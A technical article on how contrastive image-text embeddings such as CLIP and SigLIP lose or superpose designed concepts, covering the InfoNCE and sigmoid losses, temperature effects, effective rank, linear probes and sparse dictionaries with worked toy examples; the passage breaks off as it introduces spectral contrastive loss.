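# Dimensional collapse and superposition in contrastive embeddings of many synthetic concepts

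## Contrastive embeddings, designed concepts and how a concept gets lost

A contrastive image-text model has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. These vectors are called embeddings, and the number of coordinates in each is the embedding width, *d*. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

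Designers fix an embedding's width, or number of dimensions, before training, but the images and captions may vary in far more properties than the embedding has dimensions. The embeddings may then occupy only some of the available dimensions, which is called dimensional collapse, and some properties may be lost. Or the model may keep more properties than it has dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The width, the number of properties and the loss's temperature setting all affect which of these happens, and therefore whether the properties can later be read from the embeddings. No published study appears to vary all three in an image-text model and then test the readout. The evidence comes from theory, small training experiments, simulations and measurements of deployed models, and applying findings from one of these settings to another is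 an inference.

### The loss

CLIP's image encoder is a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and its text encoder is a transformer. A linear map projects each encoder's output to the shared width, and the model rescales the result to length one, so the dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. For a batch of *N* image-caption pairs, the model computes all *N* × *N* similarities, and the loss uses them to classify which caption belongs to each image and which image belongs to each caption.

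The name of this loss is InfoNCE. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image *i* and $v_i$ for the embedding of its caption, it reads

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right)$$

The number τ is the temperature. Suppose the right caption has similarity 0.8 with an image and a wrong caption has 0.6. At τ = 1 the right caption gets about 1.2 times the weight of the wrong one, at τ = 0.07 about 17 times, and at τ = 0.01 nearly 500 million times. A low temperature therefore magnifies small differences in similarity. CLIP learns its temperature along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07, and a limit keeps it from falling below 0.01.

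The denominators above average over the batch, as in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (Gui, Ma and Ma, 2025). Most code sums instead, which adds a constant log *N* to the loss but doesn't affect training. Later sections use the averaged form because it is easier to calculate with. With averaging, an encoder that sends every input to the same point has a loss of zero for any batch size, and any better encoder has a negative loss.

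Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, arrived at the averaged form from the other side. They took a single encoder *f* trained on pairs of views of the same image, subtracted the logarithm of the number of mismatched examples, and let that number grow without limit. The loss then splits into two terms:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\, f(x)\cdot f(y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x')/\tau}$$

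Here *x* and *y* are a matched pair and *x′* is an unrelated example. The left term is smallest when matched inputs have identical embeddings. The right term is smallest when the embeddings spread evenly over the whole sphere, if an encoder can achieve this. Wang and Isola note that such an encoder may not exist, for instance when the data vary in fewer dimensions than the sphere has.

### Data with known answers

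Suppose an experimenter renders images of single objects, choosing a shape, a colour and a size for each, and writes the captions from the same choices. Each of these properties is a designed concept, meaning that its true value is recorded for every example. With *k* concepts of *n* values each, there are $n^k$ combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) calls the set of these combinations the concept space. One of the paper's test sets, dSprites, has six concepts: shape, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour.

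Other experiments use concepts that are either present or absent, with *s* of the *k* concepts active in each example. Converting between the two designs is easy. For example, six concepts with ten values each become 60 present-or-absent concepts, with exactly six active in each image.

Which concepts the embeddings keep depends on the captions as much as on the images. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) divides the factors behind an image-text pair into content, which both sides always share, style, which may change between them, and factors that belong to one side only. It proves that contrastive training can recover the content. An experimenter who leaves size out of the captions should therefore expect the embeddings to lack it, and a failed probe for size would not be evidence of collapse. The proof covers the content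 only as a block, up to an invertible transformation of the whole block, so the embeddings preserve every shared concept but do not necessarily give any of them its own coordinate or direction.

When a tool fails to read "wooden" from the embeddings of ordinary photographs, the labels may be bad, the embedding may lack the concept, or the embedding may hold it in a form that the tool cannot read. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders, a tool defined below, arguing that nobody can diagnose a low score without knowing the true features. Designed concepts help separate these explanations, because one can render two images that differ only in size and compare their embeddings. If the two embeddings coincide, the concept was lost in the embedding, and if they differ reliably, the tool failed to read a concept that was there.

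Someone who trains a contrastive model on designed concepts knows the colour of every object but not which direction in the embedding space represents colour. Uselis and colleagues estimate that direction by averaging the embeddings of all examples that share a value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can check a recovered direction against the true one, because they generate the vectors themselves as sums of 16,384 directions that they chose in a 768-dimensional space.

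### Spectrum and effective rank

To measure how many dimensions a set of embeddings uses, take the embeddings $z_i$ of all images, say, and let $\bar z$ be their mean. Their covariance matrix is

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{\top}$$

The eigenvalues of *C* are the variances of the embeddings along *d* perpendicular directions, and the spectrum lists them in descending order. If all embeddings are the same vector, every eigenvalue is zero, which *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) calls complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, which the paper reports in a contrastive model trained on ImageNet photographs, only some of the eigenvalues drop to zero.

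Counting the non-zero eigenvalues is of little use in practice, because most embedding matrices have full rank in the strict numerical sense, as Tsitsulin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, point out. A softer count is the effective rank. Divide *C* by the sum of its eigenvalues, so that its trace is one, and compute

$$r=\frac{1}{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)}=\frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

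This quantity, also called the participation ratio, equals *d* when all directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all of it. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the participation ratio never exceeds the true rank.

Embeddings that vary in more dimensions can have a lower effective rank, as two spectra of width four show. The spectrum (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has variance in only two dimensions, and its squares sum to 0.5, so *r* = 2. The spectrum (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has variance in all four, but its squares sum to 0.52, so *r* = 1.92. Each of the three weak directions in the second set of embeddings may still hold a readable concept, provided the noise in that direction is even weaker.

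Some studies use the entropy of the spectrum instead, and this choice can reverse a comparison, so an effective rank is hard to interpret without its formula. The exponential of the entropy is 2 for the first spectrum and 2.56 for the second. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains, entropy is more sensitive to a long tail of small eigenvalues. A popular variant applies the entropy to the singular values of the embedding matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues when the embeddings have mean zero. This variant raises the value for the second spectrum to 3.58.

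The measured participation ratio also depends on sample size. Chun and colleagues derive an approximation for this bias, which reduces to $1/r_{\text{measured}} \approx 1/r + 1/P$ when all coordinates are available, where *r* is the true effective rank and *P* is the number of examples. Embeddings with a true effective rank of 200 would have a measured rank of about 143 on 500 examples. A comparison between a small concept space and a large one should therefore use the same number of examples for both or correct for the difference.

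### Four outcomes with the same effective rank

Four things can happen to designed concepts in an embedding of limited width, and a toy arrangement of points can illustrate each one. These arrangements do not come from a trained model.

**Unused dimensions.** The data share two concepts, colour (red or blue) and shape (square or round), and the width is three. The four combinations sit at the corners of a square drawn on the floor of a room. Nothing uses the height, and nothing is missing. Gui and colleagues trained networks on something close to this case: pairs of 20-dimensional inputs that shared two factors, with output width three. The embeddings settled at an intrinsic dimension of two. (Intrinsic dimension counts the coordinates needed to move around within the set of embeddings. A curved surface in a room has intrinsic dimension two but can have an effective rank of three, so the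 two measures are not interchangeable.)

**Collapse with feature suppression.** The data now have a third concept, size, which the captions mention. The embeddings still sit at the same four corners on the floor, so a large red square has exactly the same embedding as a small one. This can happen when the other concepts already distinguish most captions in a batch, so storing size would lower the loss only a little.

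**Superposition.** Consider a two-dimensional embedding of three concepts, each either present or absent. Each concept has a unit arrow in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two, and an example's embedding is the sum of the arrows of its active concepts. If one concept is active, reading the embedding along that concept's arrow gives 1, and reading it along either of the other arrows gives −½, a false signal called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that zeroing the negative readings recovers a single active concept exactly, but that when all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the embedding is the same as for an empty example. When two concepts are active, each of their readings falls to ½, which still exceeds a threshold of ¼. The paper uses a definition of superposition that requires both that directions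 overlap and that a single decoder can recover every concept within a stated error. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small reconstruction networks learn such arrangements when few concepts are active at a time.

**Nonlinear packing.** The width is again two, and every image has a colour, a shape and a size, each with two possible values. The eight combinations are equally spaced around a circle. Because they are all distinct, a lookup table can recover all three attributes. Suppose red fills one half of the circle and square fills a half at right angles to it. The large objects then occupy two separate arcs on opposite sides, and no straight line divides large from small.

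| Outcome | Width | Concepts | Effective rank | Best linear readout of the worst-read concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused dimensions | 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Collapse with feature suppression | 3 | 3 | 2 | 50% (chance) |
| Superposition | 2 | 3 | 2 | 100%, if never all three at once |
| Nonlinear packing | 2 | 3 | 2 | 75% |

*Values computed for the toy arrangements, with equal frequencies for the combinations that occur.*

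The effective rank is 2 in every row, so only the labels distinguish the rows. This rank is low for a space of width three, where it occurs with both a perfect embedding and one that has lost a concept. In a space of width two, the same rank is full, yet it occurs with concepts that interfere with one another and with a concept that has no direction.

This limits what one can conclude from *RankMe* (2022), which found that an entropy-based effective rank, computed without labels, predicts how well image encoders do on later tasks. The correlation holds across models trained on natural images and is useful for choosing between them, but it does not show whether a given model dropped a given concept. Trained embeddings can also mix the outcomes, with some concepts gone, some overlapping and some with a clean direction.

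### Probes, dictionaries and what their scores mean

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen embeddings to predict one known concept. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and predicts that the concept is present when the sum passes a threshold. The method needs labels, and it assumes that a flat boundary separates embeddings with the concept from those without it. CLIP's text encoder supplies such probes. The text embedding of "a photo of a cat" works as a weight vector, so comparing an image with several such prompts is linear classification. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear probes can be right about every concept in all combinations only if *d* is at least *k*. Any packing with a smaller *d* must be nonlinear or fail on some combinations, as the triangle of arrows does.

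A linear probe can therefore fail to find a concept that is still in the embedding. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear map may be unable to recover concepts even when they enter the embedding as a linear sum. Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, in which two independent concepts, each present with probability *p*, share one coordinate. The coordinate equals +1 if only the first concept is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The best linear estimate of either concept explains half of its variance, however rare the concepts are. Setting negative values to zero before estimating the first concept raises this to about 95% at *p* = 0.05.

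The choice of score also matters here. Thresholding the same coordinate at ½ gives a linear classifier for the first concept that errs only when both concepts are present, which happens once in 400 examples. Its accuracy of 99.75% is flattering, because always answering "absent" would be right 95% of the time. For rare concepts, a fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on present and absent examples, which is 97.5% here.

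A sparse dictionary starts without labels. It is a matrix *W* whose columns are learned directions, usually more of them than the embedding has coordinates, and it rebuilds each embedding *z* as *Wa*, where the list of activations *a* is mostly zeros. Classical sparse coding finds the activations by solving a separate problem for each embedding:

$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac12\lVert z-Wa\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

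A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this search with a trained encoder that picks the active directions in one pass. Both versions assume that each concept adds a fixed direction to the embedding and that few concepts are active at once. Learning *W* also requires data in which concepts occur in varied enough combinations. Nonlinear packing violates the fixed-direction assumption. CLIP's rescaling to length one probably makes that assumption less accurate too, because the amount of "red" in a rescaled sum depends on what else is in the image. This effect is inferred from the arithmetic rather than measured.

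A dictionary can be scored on its directions and its activations. For the directions, an algorithm pairs learned and true directions one to one to maximize their total similarity, and the score is the mean absolute cosine of the pairs. A score of 1 is perfect, but the score expected by chance depends on the embedding's width. Two random directions in a plane have a mean absolute cosine of 0.64, so in a narrow embedding a score that looks good may be no better than chance. For the activations, one can correlate each learned activation with the true strength of its concept, or treat the activation as a yes-or-no detector and compute F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a concept is present in 500 examples and its matched direction is active in 600, of which 400 are correct, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73.

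The abbreviation MCC stands for the matched cosine of directions in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), but for the correlation of activations in *Beyond SAEs* (2026).

Reconstruction error is a poor substitute for the measures in either group. In a simulation with 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions.

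When a dictionary scores badly, swapping its parts one at a time locates the fault. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the per-example search with the true dictionary and recovered the concepts almost perfectly, so the information needed to recover them was present. Recovery stayed poor when they ran the same search with the dictionary an SAE had learned, which showed that the fault was in the learned directions and not in the one-pass encoder. A contrastive model trained on designed concepts has no true dictionary to swap in. The averaged embeddings of Uselis and colleagues would be the natural substitute, as long as each concept has a direction to average towards.

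## Theory: how temperature changes the reward for using more dimensions

Wang and Isola split the contrastive loss into an alignment term for matched inputs and a uniformity term for unrelated ones. Perfectly matched embeddings score the same on alignment however many dimensions they use. Any reward for using another dimension therefore comes from the uniformity term, and the size of that reward depends on temperature.

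We assume for now that alignment is perfect, so an image and its caption share one unit vector *z*. The alignment term is then −1/τ for every arrangement of the vectors. The two halves of the symmetric loss are equal, so we only need to compute one.

### High temperature: the loss depends on effective rank

Take one embedding *z* and let *z′* be the embedding of an unrelated example. When τ is large, the exponent *z*·*z′*/τ is small, and the logarithm of an average exponential is close to the mean of the exponent plus half its variance:

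$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{z'}[z\cdot z']+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{z'}(z\cdot z')$$

Averaged over *z*, the first-order term is the squared length of the mean embedding, divided by τ. It is largest when all embeddings coincide, so it penalizes complete collapse. But it is zero whenever the mean embedding is zero, as it is for two opposite points, a circle or a whole sphere. As Wang and Isola remark, any zero-mean distribution minimizes the average dot product. To first order, then, the loss does not depend on how many dimensions the embeddings use.

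The second-order term does depend on it. With mean zero, the variance of *z*·*z′* for a fixed *z* is $z^\top C z$, where *C* is the covariance matrix, and averaging this over *z* gives tr(*C*²). Vectors of length one with mean zero have tr(*C*) = 1, so tr(*C*²) is exactly 1/*r*, where *r* is the effective rank in its participation-ratio form. The loss becomes

$$L\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)}{2\tau^2}\;=\;-\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{2r\tau^2}$$

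A higher effective rank lowers the loss, but the gain is inversely proportional to the square of the temperature. *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) uses the same mean-plus-variance approximation of InfoNCE, but to derive the best temperature from the variance of the similarities.

Training on the first-order term alone works badly. In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) replaced InfoNCE with a simple loss that contains only the similarity of the matched pair and the sum of the mismatched similarities. They trained image encoders on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph and tested them with linear probes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the simple loss gave 48.1% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for InfoNCE at τ = 0.3, and its embeddings were much less evenly spread. Accuracy recovered to 74.3% when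 the simple loss included only the 4,095 mismatched examples nearest to each image. The original version failed because it gave every mismatched example the same weight.

### Four concepts and enough width

The expansion holds only when τ is well above 1, and CLIP starts at 0.07. An example that can be computed exactly covers both ends of the range. Let each image have four independent concepts $c_1,\dots,c_4$, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half, and let the width be at least four. An encoder that stores *m* of them with equal strength produces

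$$z=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}(c_1,\dots,c_m)$$

The similarity of two unrelated examples is the average of *m* products $c_i c_i'$, and each product is independently +1 or −1. The average of $e^{c_i c_i'/(m\tau)}$ is cosh(1/(*m*τ)), so the average over all *m* products together is its *m*-th power. The loss is

$$L_m=-\frac1\tau+m\log\cosh\frac{1}{m\tau}$$

At τ = 0.1, encoding one concept gives −10 + log cosh 10 = −10 + 9.307 = −0.693. Encoding four gives −10 + 4 log cosh 2.5 = −10 + 4 × 1.8136 = −2.746, which lowers the loss by 2.05 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

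At τ = 10, one concept gives −0.1 + log cosh 0.1 = −0.1 + 0.00499 = −0.09501, and four give −0.1 + 4 log cosh 0.025 = −0.1 + 0.00125 = −0.09875. The difference is 0.0037 nats. The expansion predicts 3/(8τ²) = 0.00375, but it is useless at τ = 0.1, where it predicts 37.5 nats.

The absolute numbers make the contrast look a little larger than it is, because the whole loss shrinks as τ grows and an optimizer such as Adam rescales small gradients. Relative reductions give a better comparison. Measured from a fully collapsed encoder, which has a loss of zero, encoding one concept at τ = 10 achieves 96% of the reduction that encoding all four would. At τ = 0.1, it achieves 25%.

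The concepts can differ in strength. If concept *i* receives a share $w_i$ of the squared length, the loss is $-1/\tau+\sum_i\log\cosh(w_i/\tau)$. Because log cosh is convex, equal shares minimize the loss at any temperature, but how much they improve on unequal shares varies greatly with temperature.

| Temperature | One concept (*r* = 1) | Two, equal (*r* = 2) | Four, shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (*r* = 1.92) | Four, equal (*r* = 4) |
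|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.0950 | −0.0975 | −0.0974 | −0.0988 |
| 1 | −0.566 | −0.760 | −0.758 | −0.876 |
| 0.1 | −0.693 | −1.386 | −2.392 | −2.746 |
| 0.01 | −0.693 | −1.386 | −2.773 | −2.773 |

*Exact losses in nats for the four-concept example.*

At temperatures of 1 and above, the lopsided encoding of four concepts scores almost the same as two equal concepts, as its effective rank of 1.92 would suggest. At τ = 0.01, it scores the same as four equal concepts, to within a hundred-millionth of a nat. A low temperature rewards telling the combinations apart, and a weak direction separates them as well as a strong one. Each concept is then worth log 2 = 0.693 nats, because it halves the chance that an unrelated example has the same embedding. So in this example, a low temperature strongly rewards keeping all the concepts but hardly rewards a high effective rank.

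A less constrained encoder could reach a lower loss than any column of the table. The four concepts have 16 combinations, and an encoder with a width of at least 15 could place them at the corners of a simplex, where every pair of points is equally far apart and has similarity −1/15. The loss at τ = 0.1 would be −2.772, slightly below the −2.746 of the equal encoding, and the effective rank would be 15. But a large red square would then be no closer to a small red square than to a small blue circle. InfoNCE does not by itself reward giving each concept one direction, so if trained encoders do this, the cause must be the network or the data.

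### A concept that captions sometimes get wrong

Perfect alignment is a strong assumption for captions. Suppose there are two concepts, colour and size. Captions always state the colour correctly but state the right size in only 90% of pairs. Let size have a share *w* of the squared length and colour the rest. Matched pairs now have an average similarity of 1 − 0.2*w*, so storing size costs some alignment:

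$$L(w)=-\frac{1-0.2w}{\tau}+\log\cosh\frac{1-w}{\tau}+\log\cosh\frac{w}{\tau}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives tanh(*w*/τ) = tanh((1 − *w*)/τ) − 0.2. At τ = 10 this equation has no solution between 0 and 1, and the best choice is *w* = 0, which drops size and gives an effective rank of 1. The best *w* is 0.37 at τ = 1 (effective rank 1.9), 0.11 at τ = 0.1 (effective rank 1.2) and 0.011 at τ = 0.01 (effective rank 1.02).

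The effective rank therefore rises and then falls as the temperature goes down. At high temperature, the reward for spread is too small to make up for the worse alignment. At low temperature, dividing by τ turns a small difference in similarity into large odds that one caption is right. The captions are right about size nine times in ten, so the odds should be nine to one, and a small share of the length is enough to produce them. The effective rank is close to 1 at both τ = 10 and τ = 0.01, but the embedding loses size only at τ = 10. At τ = 0.01, size has a short direction of its own, which a linear probe could read perfectly in this noiseless example.

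### Low temperature: only the hardest negatives count

The gradient of the loss shows how a low temperature produces this preference for distinct embeddings. Wang and Liu differentiated InfoNCE with respect to each similarity. The pull on the matched pair is exactly as strong as all the pushes on the mismatched examples, or negatives, put together. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between input *i* and candidate *j*, the share of the push that falls on negative *j* is

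$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

They proved that the entropy of these shares falls as τ falls, so the push concentrates on the most similar negatives.

Suppose a network has so far stored only colour out of the four reliable concepts. Of the 15 other combinations, seven have the same colour as a given image, so their similarity to it is 1, and the other eight have similarity −1. Only the seven with the same colour still need to be separated from the image. At τ = 10, they receive 52% of the push, and the rest goes to captions that are already as far away as possible. They receive 87% at τ = 1 and practically all of it at τ = 0.1.

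Lowering the temperature further eventually harms training. In the limit of τ going to zero, Wang and Liu show that the loss for one example approaches

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max\left(s_{\max}-s_{ii},\,0\right)$$

where $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of the matched pair and $s_{\max}$ is that of the hardest negative. When they trained on this limiting loss directly, the model learned nothing useful. They do not give a reason, but the formula suggests one: if all embeddings are the same vector, $s_{\max}$ equals $s_{ii}$ and the loss is zero, so complete collapse is among its minimizers. The limit keeps only the part of InfoNCE that grows like 1/τ. It discards the constant part, which counts ties, and in the four-concept example that part contains the whole reward of log 2 per concept.

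At small but positive temperatures the ties still count, but other problems appear, including vanishing gradients. Suppose there is a single negative and the right caption leads it by 0.2 in similarity. The gradient with respect to the negative's similarity is 1.2 at τ = 0.1 but only 2 × 10⁻⁷ at τ = 0.01, so at the lower temperature training stops widening the gap while it is still small. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues against dividing by a temperature at all, partly for this reason. Pairs in which a wrong caption leads the right one have the opposite problem. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) considers encoders that cannot avoid some of these errors, and the resulting loss depends on the temperature and on how far the wrong caption leads. By Wang and Liu's limit this loss grows like 1/τ, so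 at a very low temperature a few bad or ambiguous pairs can dominate training.

The other problem is that the hardest negatives may not be true mismatches. The loss treats two photographs of the same breed of dog as a mismatch, and Wang and Liu argue that pushing them apart damages the structure that later tasks need. Their best temperatures were 0.2 and 0.3. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy was 63.9% at τ = 0.05, 75.4% at 0.2 and in the mid-sixties at 1.

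Designed concepts can make this problem worse. A batch of 256 examples drawn from 16 combinations contains about 15 other captions that are correct for any given image. At low temperature, most of the push would be against these captions, and no encoding of the four concepts could reduce it. Such duplicates would be rare with a million combinations. An experiment that compares small and large concept spaces at one low temperature would therefore also vary the number of false negatives, unless it removes duplicates from each batch. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these works tests it.

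Models trained at low temperatures may also generalize worse to new data. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) derives an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss, and this bound becomes more sensitive to extreme negatives as τ goes to zero. The paper treats this as a rough sign of worse generalization, but a looser bound does not show that the gap itself is larger.

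### When training also adjusts the temperature

The theorem of Gui and colleagues covers models that learn their temperature, as CLIP does, when the data vary continuously. Unlike the yes-or-no concepts above, continuous factors always have a closer neighbour to tell apart. For embeddings spread evenly around a circle, the loss falls from −2.06 at τ = 0.1 to −3.22 at τ = 0.01. For embeddings spread evenly over an ordinary sphere, which has one more dimension, it falls from −3.00 to −5.30. In general, each tenfold cut in temperature lowers the loss by about half of log 10, or 1.15 nats, for every dimension in which the embeddings vary, and no limit like log 2 applies to this reward.

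The loss of any aligned continuous encoder therefore falls to minus infinity as τ goes to zero, so the limits cannot be used to rank such encoders. To keep every quantity finite, Gui and colleagues divide the embedding space into *M* cells and round each embedding to a representative point of its cell. They call an encoder pair a minimizer if its rounded loss comes arbitrarily close to the best possible value as *M* grows.

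The theorem assumes unlimited data and encoders that can be any measurable functions. It also assumes that an ideal pair of encoders exists. An ideal pair gives matched inputs the same embedding, at the highest similarity that any two inputs reach. It also preserves as much of the statistical dependence between the two inputs as any other pair could, at every fineness of the grid. Under these assumptions every minimizer has three properties:

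- Matched inputs have the maximum similarity.
- The loss keeps falling as τ falls, so the best temperature is zero in the limit.
- The intrinsic dimension of the embeddings equals that of the ideal pair, whatever the width.

The reasoning behind the last property is that an encoder with fewer dimensions loses some of the shared information, while one with more breaks alignment because it must fill the extra dimensions with variation that the other input does not share. This goes beyond Wang and Isola, whose optimum requires embeddings to cover the whole sphere, which is possible only if the width happens to fit the data.

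The theorem applies most naturally to continuous properties such as position and size, and it implies less about designed concepts than it seems to. The paper defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of linear dimensions from which some one-to-one measurable map can produce the embeddings. Such maps can be very irregular. For example, interleaving the decimal digits of two numbers gives a single number from which both can be recovered, so the definition, read literally, would assign one dimension to a plane. The theorem therefore appears to need a smoothness condition, which real networks satisfy in practice. Even with that condition, a single curve can pass through 16 points, so matching the intrinsic dimension does not require one dimension per concept when the concepts have finitely many values.

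The synthetic test with two shared factors and an output width of three ended at the predicted dimension of two. The other two properties also held, as the similarity of matched pairs concentrated near 1 and the learned temperature fell towards zero. But the embeddings also became nearly equal in length, although the training did not force this. Vectors of equal length in three dimensions lie on a sphere, whose surface is two-dimensional, so this test could hardly have found a dimension above two.

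In a second, more convincing test, Gui and colleagues trained networks on 20-dimensional inputs with five shared factors and varied the output width up to 20, with 50 repetitions. The estimated dimension and the accuracy of matching unseen pairs both levelled off once the width passed five, and the estimate approached five. The result was similar when the factors entered one input only through cubes, sines and logarithms.

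On real data, the estimated dimension was also far below the width. For bone marrow cells with measurements of both gene activity and surface proteins, it never exceeded 10 at widths of up to 29. It was about 8 for ImageNetV2 photographs paired with class names, and about 9 for YFCC photographs paired with written descriptions. In all three cases the temperature fell towards zero. However, the two image experiments trained small networks on the outputs of a pretrained CLIP model rather than on pixels, with 8,000 training pairs each. Estimates based on distances between neighbours also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high and the sample is small, so these results do not show that images and captions share only eight or nine concepts.

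The same paper includes a case where the main assumption fails. When the encoders had two layers instead of five, they were too weak to align the inputs, and training could end with the two embeddings in a matched pair at right angles. The estimated intrinsic dimension was still two, so a correct dimension does not prove that the embeddings are useful.

### The sigmoid loss has temperature thresholds

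SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP, replaces InfoNCE with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as matched or mismatched. With *t* = 1/τ and a bias *b*, a matched pair contributes $\log(1+e^{-t\,u_i\cdot v_i+b})$ and a mismatched pair contributes $\log(1+e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_j-b})$. With this loss, the temperature can completely change which arrangement of embeddings is optimal.

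Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024), in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, found the exact optimum for *N* pairs when the width is at least *N* and *b* equals *t*. For four or more pairs there are two thresholds:

- If *t* > ((*N* − 1)/*N*) log(*N* − 3), images and captions align perfectly and form a simplex.
- If *t* < ½ log((*N* − 2)/2), all images sit at one point and all captions at the opposite point.

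For the 16 combinations in the earlier example, the simplex is optimal when τ is below 0.42, and the two-point arrangement is optimal when τ is above 1.03. For 1,000 pairs, the thresholds are about 0.14 and 0.32. Between the two thresholds, matched pairs align partly, and they align more closely as *t* grows.

In the two-point arrangement, each modality collapses completely to a single point, so the embeddings lose every concept. This arrangement can be optimal because each image has one right caption and *N* − 1 wrong ones. At high temperature, every image-caption pair has roughly equal influence, so the wrong captions together outweigh the right one. InfoNCE avoids this because its pull on the matched pair always equals its total push on the mismatched pairs. Under the same condition on width, InfoNCE's optimum is the simplex at every temperature.

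Lee and colleagues tested the theorem by optimizing the vectors directly, without a network, and the vectors changed from one arrangement to the other at the theorem's thresholds. A small two-layer encoder showed a similar pattern. However, the theorem fixes *b* = *t*, while SigLIP models learn the two separately. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) reports that one SigLIP 2 model learned *t* ≈ 117.8, a temperature of about 0.0085.

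### Minimizers and trained networks

If the temperature is free to fall toward zero, many arrangements of a finite dataset minimize the loss. Bangachev and colleagues proved that the sigmoid loss approaches its lowest possible value as the temperature goes to zero, for any arrangement in which every matched pair is more similar than every mismatched pair. InfoNCE requires only that each input be more similar to its own partner than to any other candidate. With one example for each combination of the four concepts, the equal encoding, the lopsided encoding, the simplex and 16 points around a circle all qualify, although their effective ranks range from 1.92 to 15. Which arrangement training produces must therefore depend on the network, the optimizer and when training stops.

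Even when theory determines the geometry, trained networks may not reach it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that, under stated conditions and with no limit on width, the exact InfoNCE minimizers at two temperatures differ only by a rescaling of all squared distances, which would leave the participation ratio unchanged. But the paper's networks, trained on 500,000 small images, had participation ratios of 67.7 at one temperature and 27.9 at the other. Similarly, temperature does not affect where training converges in the theory of *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025), but in its experiments embeddings of different classes became more similar as the temperature rose.

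The direction of the effect is not settled either. Wang and Liu's embeddings became less evenly spread as the temperature rose, but effective rank increased with temperature in *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026), which counts examples of the same class as matches. In the unreliable-caption example, a single loss can produce both effects over different ranges of τ, although nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

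The formulas also treat all concepts as interchangeable, but colour may be much easier for a network to extract from an image than shape. At τ = 10, a network that learns colour first has already achieved 96% of the possible reduction in loss. Whether it then learns shape before training ends depends on the architecture, learning rate and number of steps, none of which appear in the formula for the minimum.

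## Theory: what happens when concepts outnumber dimensions

In the calculations so far, the embedding had at least one dimension per concept. When concepts outnumber dimensions, an encoder can either leave some concepts out or fit all their combinations into the available dimensions. The loss function determines which option gives the lower loss, and for one contrastive loss there is an exact answer.

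### A loss that discards the weakest components

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proposed a relative of InfoNCE that has squares where InfoNCE has exponentials:

$$L(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\,f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\big)^2$$

*x* and *x*⁺ are two altered copies of the same image, *x*⁻ is an unrelated example, and the embeddings can have any length. In linear-probe tests, networks trained with this loss matched or outperformed networks trained with several standard methods.

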